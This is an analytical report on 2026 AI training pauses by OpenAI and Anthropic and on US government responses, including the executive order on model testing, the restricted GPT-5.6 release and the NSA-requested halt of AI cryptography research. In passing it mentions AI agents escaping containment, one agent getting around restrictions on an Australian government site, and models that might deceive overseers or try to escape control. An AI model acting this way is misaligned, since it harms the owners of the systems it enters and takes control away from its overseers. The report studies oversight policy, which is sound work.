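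OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October. The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traced the original escape to a configuration error.

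The delay to that one model was longer than the pause. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment work, so it lost any training it could not reuse.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest run stayed on hold | Smaller runs, evaluations, customer products | 18 August, after the two weeks |
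| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Some training of unreleased models | Public products | Around 1 September, afterwards |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for businesses | 25 September, during the pause |

The last pause was the only one that officials had a public opportunity to object to while it was happening, and it lasted six days. However, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the company was still paused until 23 October. Those four weeks of apparent inactivity are a somewhat better test of whether officials would tolerate a pause than the actual six days.

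### What the companies and their staff asked for

The first request came in the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

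The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate halt, so an official who thought current models were safe could have supported the letter. Forlini said the letter also called for coordination between countries, which implied an arrangement with China.

Amodei went further in September, calling for development to slow so that safeguards could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. On 23 September, three days after the escape and two days before OpenAI announced its wider pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable. He also called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council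 OpenAI will slow down*).

The companies were vaguer about what they wanted Washington to do. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, and "verifiable" suggests that someone would inspect each company's training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. The passage does not specify whether the government or the company should impose this requirement.

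In October OpenAI asked for government action to "shift incentives", make monitoring and coordination easier, and encourage countries to work together. It promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon". Until those appeared, officials could fairly say they had no definite proposal to accept or reject. OpenAI had also said it would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", which reduced the pressure on Washington to decide.

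Officials also had reasons to suspect the companies' motives. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Nolan's view, were competing to look more attentive to safety. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing because it can use some of the idle machines to serve customers. A developer in the lead also benefits if everyone else has to stop. But these suspicions do not explain the pauses very well, because each company stopped some training before it had any assurance that rivals would do the same.

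### How officials replied

In Ireland on 13 September, Trump responded to the calls to slow down. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said on 20 September that companies worried about their models could simply stop. Both spoke before OpenAI announced its second pause, so they were responding to a proposal for a general slowdown.

Taken literally, Kratsios's answer gave developers permission to pause. This was consistent with the AI Action Plan, which he had signed and which let developers decide whether to release open models. But he also rejected the main request of the July letter, which was for a way to slow every leading developer at once. The signatories already knew that their own companies could stop. Under Kratsios's answer, any company that stopped alone would have to bear the consequences.

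Kratsios's remark is only a limited guide to what the government will do, because an adviser's public comment does not bind the Pentagon. An official who tells a company it is free to stop may also be expressing doubt that it is really worried. OpenAI stopped the affected run after an incident on the day Kratsios spoke, but the timing appears to be a coincidence.

After his September meeting with Xi, Trump complained to reporters that "they" wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead of China, and said it would keep its lead. Condon took this, and Trump's refusal to slow AI development, to mean that he planned no crackdown. A president who refuses to impose a slowdown can still let a company slow itself, and Condon's report on OpenAI's pause contains no criticism of the company by Trump. But Condon also wrote that Trump believed AI fears were overblown, so a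 developer explaining a long pause would face an already sceptical president.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, commented on two kinds of help the government might give, antitrust relief and an approval process. Both are important to whether companies can pause together. Sacks had already left office, so his comments are evidence of opinion among Trump's allies rather than of policy.

A single company is generally free to train less, but competitors that agree to do so may look like a cartel, whatever their reasons, because they are jointly holding back new products. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Officials could reduce the legal risk by approving a voluntary agreement of the kind the Defense Production Act allows. If they do nothing, the risk remains, so the administration could discourage a joint pause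 without ordering anyone to keep training.

Under an approval process, an agency would decide whether a model could go ahead, so companies would not need to agree among themselves. The process would also bind developers that did not want to slow down. But it would give officials a say over the companies' products, and those officials might refuse a release for reasons unrelated to safety.

The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, two days before OpenAI's pause was due to end, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord on self-policing. The timing suggests that a pause by a leading developer did not disrupt the White House's dealings with the industry. The accord also matches Kratsios's approach, since both left the companies responsible for restraining themselves.

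Some politicians wanted more restraint. The Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders on 10 August had influenced OpenAI's decision to slow down. In the statements Condon reported, the civilian agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had visited commented only on the damage, not on whether OpenAI should continue training. A spokesman for the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had reached no private information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases.

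### The security agencies' public silence

The main news reports on the pauses contain almost nothing about what the security agencies thought. Condon quotes Trump and two civilian agencies, while Forlini and Nolan describe the views of the companies and outside experts. None of the three articles includes a comment from the Pentagon, the NSA or an intelligence official. Security officials may have commented elsewhere, publicly or in private.

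The Pentagon's actions are more informative. At the end of August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its first pause, the department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its staff portal. Officials had probably planned this well before the announcement, so it was not a reward for caution. But they could have delayed it to show displeasure, and did not.

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic was public from the first day, and a similar campaign against OpenAI would very probably have come to light by December. The lack of a visible dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that the government did not openly punish OpenAI. It is poor evidence against private pressure, because a phone call warning that the next contract was in doubt might have stayed secret.

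The agencies may have had little to object to. The deployed models kept working, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI was also pausing to contain models that could break into well-protected computers, a danger the NSA is responsible for countering. A security official could welcome that pause without supporting the wider case for slowing down. The agencies would be less likely to approve if a company stopped over a danger they did not recognise, such as signs of deception in a model with no unusual hacking skill.

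Officials might also have been more concerned about how late they heard of these incidents than about the pauses. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. If American agencies faced similar delays, they would have good reason to demand earlier warnings. A warning requirement could help a company that wanted to pause by giving it an established way to explain what it had found, or it could give officials a chance to argue against stopping.

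### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, three days after OpenAI restarted training, when the public still believed training was paused. The timing does not show that the pause prompted the announcement, because the summer's AI incidents, the companies' calls for action and the agreement with China had all given the White House reasons to organise its work on AI.

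The group's membership could affect how the government responds to the next developer that stops. Jay Clayton, an intelligence chief, leads it, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a member. Officials who see AI mainly as a source of military advantage, or as a danger in adversaries' hands, are therefore well placed to shape that response. They are also better able than most to understand classified evidence that a model is dangerous.

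The task force's coordinating role is broad enough to include the pace of development but does not require it to address the subject. Its 120-day deadline, counted from the announcement, falls on 1 February 2027, so by 6 December 2026 slightly more than half of that time had passed.

It would be most useful if it named an official whom a developer should tell when it stops training, since Trump's June directives did not. It could also clarify whether companies may discuss a joint pause without risking prosecution for collusion. If it recommends only ways to get new models into government faster, that would suggest that two OpenAI pauses had not persuaded officials to plan for another.

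### Whether a longer or wider pause would meet the same response

Based on these cases, the government would very probably leave a single developer alone again if it stopped some training for two weeks to fix a specific fault and kept its products running. This prediction is less certain for pauses that are longer, involve more companies or have a less definite end.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to affect customers much. OpenAI launched Astra within weeks of its first pause, so the agencies did not wait long for a new model. A six-month pause would probably deprive them of at least one new release, and the Pentagon's strategy makes the speed of delivering new models a criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials who had no reason to act in September might then ask when the company would resume and whether it still deserved the next contract.

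Repeated short pauses could have a similar effect. OpenAI's two pauses added up to 25 days in roughly three months. At that rate, some of its most important training would be stopped for more than a quarter of the year. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's hold on its largest training run is the best evidence about a pause with no fixed end. The company wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and in August it gave no restart date. This resembles the open-ended safety pause that many people worry the government would not accept. But the hold covered only one run, most outsiders could not see what difference the run's absence made, and the company kept training other models. An official could therefore overlook it much more easily than a complete stop.

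Kratsios's answer was easy to give because if one worried company stops, the country still gets new models from its competitors. But if every leading developer took his advice at the same time, American frontier development would stop without any government decision. Trump had promised to keep the country's lead over China, so he could hardly treat an industry-wide pause as a private matter for the companies.

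The government's consent would matter more in that case too. Companies that stopped separately, each for its own reasons, might avoid the antitrust problem, but each would have to trust the others not to resume. A formal agreement would solve the trust problem but increase the legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability might make a joint pause easier for the security agencies to accept, because they could prepare for it, but it would also give them more time to oppose it.

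## Slowdowns that the government itself requested

In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told AI companies that if they were worried about their models, they should stop on their own. By the end of November three leading companies had halted a line of research because the NSA asked them to, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Officials had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June and designed a system for testing models before release. When officials gave reasons, they cited hackers, spies and code-breaking. No public account describes officials asking a company to slow down because a model's own aims seemed wrong.

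### From drug approval to voluntary testing

The White House began to rethink its light-touch policy after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software flaws people had missed for decades. In the first week of May 2026, officials were considering prerelease checks on new models, according to The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026). One version would have required companies to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

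On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that future models which might create vulnerabilities should reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, and the maker has to supply the evidence. Hassett wanted to protect business and government networks from cyber risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He expected the process to apply first to Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*.

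Taken literally, Hassett's comparison implied that officials could keep a model off the market until its developer had proved it safe. But he was talking about hacking, so a model that deceived its own developers but was of little use to hackers might have passed such a test.

The idea met resistance inside and outside the government. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's remark. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still helped lead the president's council of science advisers, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American AI companies alone.

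A leaked draft of the order was much less strict than drug approval. Companies could choose to give the government their most capable models 90 days before launch, and one clause ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

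Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, replied that the draft was voluntary, so it could hardly block anyone. He was right about the law, but a company that joined the scheme might still have had to wait three months to sell a finished model. The government's tests would have delayed the launch less if they had run alongside the company's own preparations. The company could have kept training its next model throughout, so Trump's worry about the lead applied more to sales and adoption than to research.

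Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The new period was up to 30 days, shorter than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The text published by the White House keeps the clause against compulsory licensing and applies it to the "development" of models as well as their release. Officials therefore could not use the order's section on frontier models to stop a training run. Developers may ask for an assessment of a model still "under development", which could alert the government to a danger before training ends, but Trump did not specify what should happen after an alarming result.

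Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to its classified NSA benchmarks and government-managed review period as signs that the scheme might be less optional than it looked. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". Sacks had reportedly feared that voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory. Within a month, officials had restricted three models from two companies.

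### Who would judge the models

Meanwhile, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were competing to control testing, as the Washington Post reported and Görgen recounts. The department's testing centre, CAISI, had carried out 40 evaluations of AI models before their release. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the details from its website within days.

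Görgen argues this dispute matters more than the cancelled ceremony. The FDA is a civilian regulator whose decisions companies can challenge in court, while intelligence agencies work in secret and answer mainly to congressional committees. His comparison is fair, but secrecy has a purpose here because publishing exactly how a model breaks into computers would help attackers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access.

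The choice of tester also affects which dangers the government finds. Trump's order directs the NSA to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", whereas the tests under NSM-25 also covered models acting maliciously on their own. CAISI can still examine this behaviour with a developer's consent, but the 2026 order does not direct it to.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Three weeks after signing the order, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office.

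Neither office had any evident legal power to choose OpenAI's customers. The closest basis was a provision in the June order for developers and officials to select trusted partners together, but it was part of a voluntary framework that did not yet exist. The framework was due by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

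OpenAI still had good reason to agree, because the Commerce Department was already restricting two Anthropic models and might have issued a similar order if OpenAI had refused. But that risk cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials had already previewed what GPT-5.6 could do.

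*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". About 20 companies got the model at first. Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and hoped to launch more widely a couple of weeks later.

He got roughly the timetable he wanted, since OpenAI was free to release GPT-5.6 widely in July, after CAISI's additional tests. No ruling was published on what the model had to pass or who could have refused its release. OpenAI lost about two weeks of wider sales, and none of the reports suggests that officials asked it to slow its training.

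The source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The source added that this was "what's happening with models of that caliber". If so, the administration was already applying an informal rule to any model with strong hacking skills.

A public warning that month supports this explanation. In it, the cyber agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within a year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Officials from the NSA and the US civilian cyber agency, CISA, signed the statement. If that forecast was right, holding back one American model could give defenders only a little more time.

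### The testing framework shown in August

A White House testing framework encouraged developers to submit their most advanced models for government tests before public release, according to *白宫大模型测试计划推出两周* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to a private briefing on the framework in early August. Staff from the National Cyber Director's office handed out paper copies, which participants had to leave behind, though they could take handwritten notes.

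By 20 August, more than two weeks later, the White House had still not published the framework, and companies that had attended the briefing had many unanswered questions. Three unnamed people said officials had mentioned a public event that month without giving further details. These details come from 金融界, which was relaying a story from Sina Finance, so they are less certain than the text of the June order.

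The missing details had not delayed the launch of leading models, but some developers were slowing down for their own reasons. OpenAI had announced its first training pause two days earlier. A company that paused training could not consult the framework to learn whether officials would help confirm a fault or what they would expect before training resumed. Outsiders could not check whether the tests covered anything besides hacking.

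### Models that officials reportedly turned down

The government may have held back more models than the public knows about. VandeHei claimed in Axios on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than it admits and occasionally slows them. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

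VandeHei's claim about rejected models rests on one outlet's anonymous sourcing, and he does not say how many people told him. He seems to mean models beyond GPT-5.6 and the two Anthropic models already publicly known to have faced restrictions, but "several" could refer to just those three.

The word "rejected" is also ambiguous. An agency could reject a model for its own use, advise against its release, or threaten the developer with an export order, and these would affect the developer very differently. The June order does not let the NSA forbid a release. VandeHei's claim is still plausible, because the GPT-5.6 case showed that a developer may comply with a request that has no clear legal force.

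If VandeHei's account is true, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial that it oversees AI models. In that case, officials might have stopped a model because it behaved deceptively or resisted control, but VandeHei gives no reasons for the rejections, so they are not evidence either way.

### Why a weakness in encryption matters

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that a computer can create quickly but would take impractically long to solve. This lets a customer send a password to a bank without others on the network being able to read it. Phones use related mathematics to check that a software update comes from the phone's maker.

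A shortcut through one of those mathematical problems would affect every product that relied on it. Programmers can repair an ordinary flaw by changing one program, but a flaw in the mathematics forces organisations to replace the encryption itself, including in old equipment that nobody can update. Replacing it also cannot protect information that a spy has already copied. The NSA warned in an advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means.

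The replacement, called post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The federal government had already moved its deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

### What the companies found and what the NSA asked

In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the findings to the government and later disclosed them in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

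VandeHei adds that Google was also making progress, though less, and that all three companies had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request at that point.

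The intelligence officials who feared Chinese theft had reason to worry about the companies' security. On 8 September, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA had warned that Chinese companies were using distillation to copy American frontier models on an "industrial scale". A half-finished method for breaking encryption would be much more valuable than a chatbot's answers, and a company that stops researching such methods has less for spies to steal.

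On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. VandeHei writes that the agency acted sooner than even the companies had expected, and that they welcomed its guidance. The NSA called the danger "significant". Otto noted, however, that in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, the agency saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true if attackers cannot yet use the weaknesses but might learn to before organisations finish replacing their systems.

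The warning still caused alarm. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

### Conflicting accounts of who stopped

| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, two unnamed sources | Paused since October | Paused; no date given | At a standstill since November |
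| VandeHei in Axios | Asked to pause; unclear whether it did | Asked to pause; unclear whether it did | Asked to pause; unclear whether it did |
| Joint statement, 5 December | No pause announced | No pause announced | Did not take part |

Reuters gives the most specific account, and it is probably broadly right. Its sources knew when individual companies had stopped and described frustrated researchers. VandeHei reports only that he could not establish whether everyone had complied, which does not contradict Reuters. The companies had an obvious reason not to mention a pause in their statement, since they were also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

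Altman came close to confirming the arrangement. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called encryption a "special case" and said the government had "correctly" decided to control how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He had been much less happy about officials choosing the customers for GPT-5.6.

The pause probably did not cover all work on cryptography. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI used the present tense to describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic also published research that slightly reduced its confidence in two post-quantum standards. It may have finished that research before October, and the companies said it was unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported. Still, an outsider would not have guessed from those papers that Anthropic had paused any work.

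The dates are less certain. Wheatley puts the NSA's order in the last week of November or the first days of December, which is too late for Anthropic if it stopped in October at the agency's request. The NSA may have asked the companies at different times, or made an informal request first and a firmer one later. If Reuters' dates are correct, Anthropic stopped weeks before Google did.

### The rules the NSA is considering

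The NSA has sent AI companies proposals for lasting restrictions, according to Reuters. Under the proposals, people in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to show the agency any significant code-breaking discovery first and limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to limit the search for such weaknesses.

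Reuters could not establish whether the government would make these rules compulsory or which agency would enforce them. Officials usually require clearances for secret government work and have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department, which traditionally controls cryptography exports, might be able to impose part of the scheme, since it had already shown in its June order to Anthropic that it could cut off a company's foreign staff from a model.

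Foreign staff would bear much of the burden. Companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the plan will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s but eventually gave up. Shafi Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer, made a similar argument about slowing research, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it approvingly in their statement.

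Defence officials used this argument against a general AI pause in 2023, and it now counts against the NSA. It is strong against a permanent ban, because other researchers will probably find the same weaknesses eventually, but weaker against a halt of several months, which would give organisations time to replace the encryption most at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish making this change in their own systems in the first half of 2027. The reports mention no end date for the halt. If it lasted until the federal deadline of 2030, foreign researchers would have more than three years to catch up.

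The companies point out that finding a weakness early gives people time to act, so stopping the search could also hurt defenders by letting an adversary find other weaknesses first. Whether the NSA's request made the country safer depends on how likely China was to steal the American results and how soon it would have reached them on its own.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because Anthropic reportedly stopped one line of research but kept developing its models, and 90 days is shorter than the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

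Soghoian also distrusts the NSA. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and he said that outsiders cannot tell "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as Wheatley quotes him. If the agency saw every discovery first, it could exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. Its prompt public warning in December is evidence that it put defence first that time, but a rule would also apply when it had stronger reasons to keep quiet.

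### What officials feared in each case

| Case | What slowed down | Reported danger | Doubts about the model's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting debate, May and June | Nothing directly | Hackers using new models | None reported |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Wider release, by about two weeks | Hacking ability like that of Mythos | None reported |
| Testing framework, August | No leading model by 20 August | Details not public | Not known |
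| Unreleased models, dates not given | "Several" models, according to VandeHei | Not given | Not known |
| Cryptography, from October | One line of research | Code-breaking and Chinese theft | None reported |

The debate over vetting and the limit on GPT-5.6 arose from concern that people would misuse models. Theft and secrecy were the main concerns in the cryptography halt, where officials worried about a discovery as well as a model. Officials are not reported to have asked a company to stop training a model in any of these cases.

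A misaligned model that tries to escape its developer's control is more dangerous if it can break into computers. A developer that found both misalignment and hacking skill in a model could probably get the NSA's attention, because the agency already tests for hacking ability, but a developer whose model only deceived its overseers would have no comparable case to cite.

Officials might also find evidence of misalignment harder to judge than a mathematical result, which the NSA's code-breakers can check for themselves. Signs of misalignment usually come from a model's behaviour in tests, and experts can disagree about whether a suspicious answer reflects a hidden aim, a misunderstanding or a badly designed test.

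Misuse and misalignment also call for different remedies. When the danger is misuse, the government can limit access to people it trusts and keep using the model itself. It allowed approved partners to use GPT-5.6, and it wanted a small team to continue the cryptography research under its supervision. A misaligned model may be unsafe for everyone, including the security agencies, so a developer that paused over misalignment would be asking officials to give up a capability that access limits let them keep.

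Even so, the cryptography halt weakens the claim that competition with China rules out any pause. NSA officials knew that Chinese researchers would continue, but asked American companies to stop because they thought the immediate danger was greater. A company could make the same argument about a misaligned model if it had equally convincing evidence, though a halt in all frontier training would be a far greater loss to the country than a halt in one field of mathematics.

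The halt also shows that the government can get rival companies to stop the same work. In September, when their leaders wanted help slowing the whole industry, Kratsios had left each company to decide for itself. If Reuters is right, the NSA then got three competitors to stop within about two months, without a new law or a published agreement between them. The companies were willing, and the work was a small part of their business, so a joint training pause would be much harder to arrange. But officials could at least begin the same way, with a private request to each company.

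A developer that wanted official support for a pause would have to consider what the NSA might ask for in return. If the agency treated evidence of misalignment as it proposes to treat code-breaking, it would see the findings first, and only staff with clearances could investigate them. The developer might then be unable to use some of the researchers best able to repair the model.
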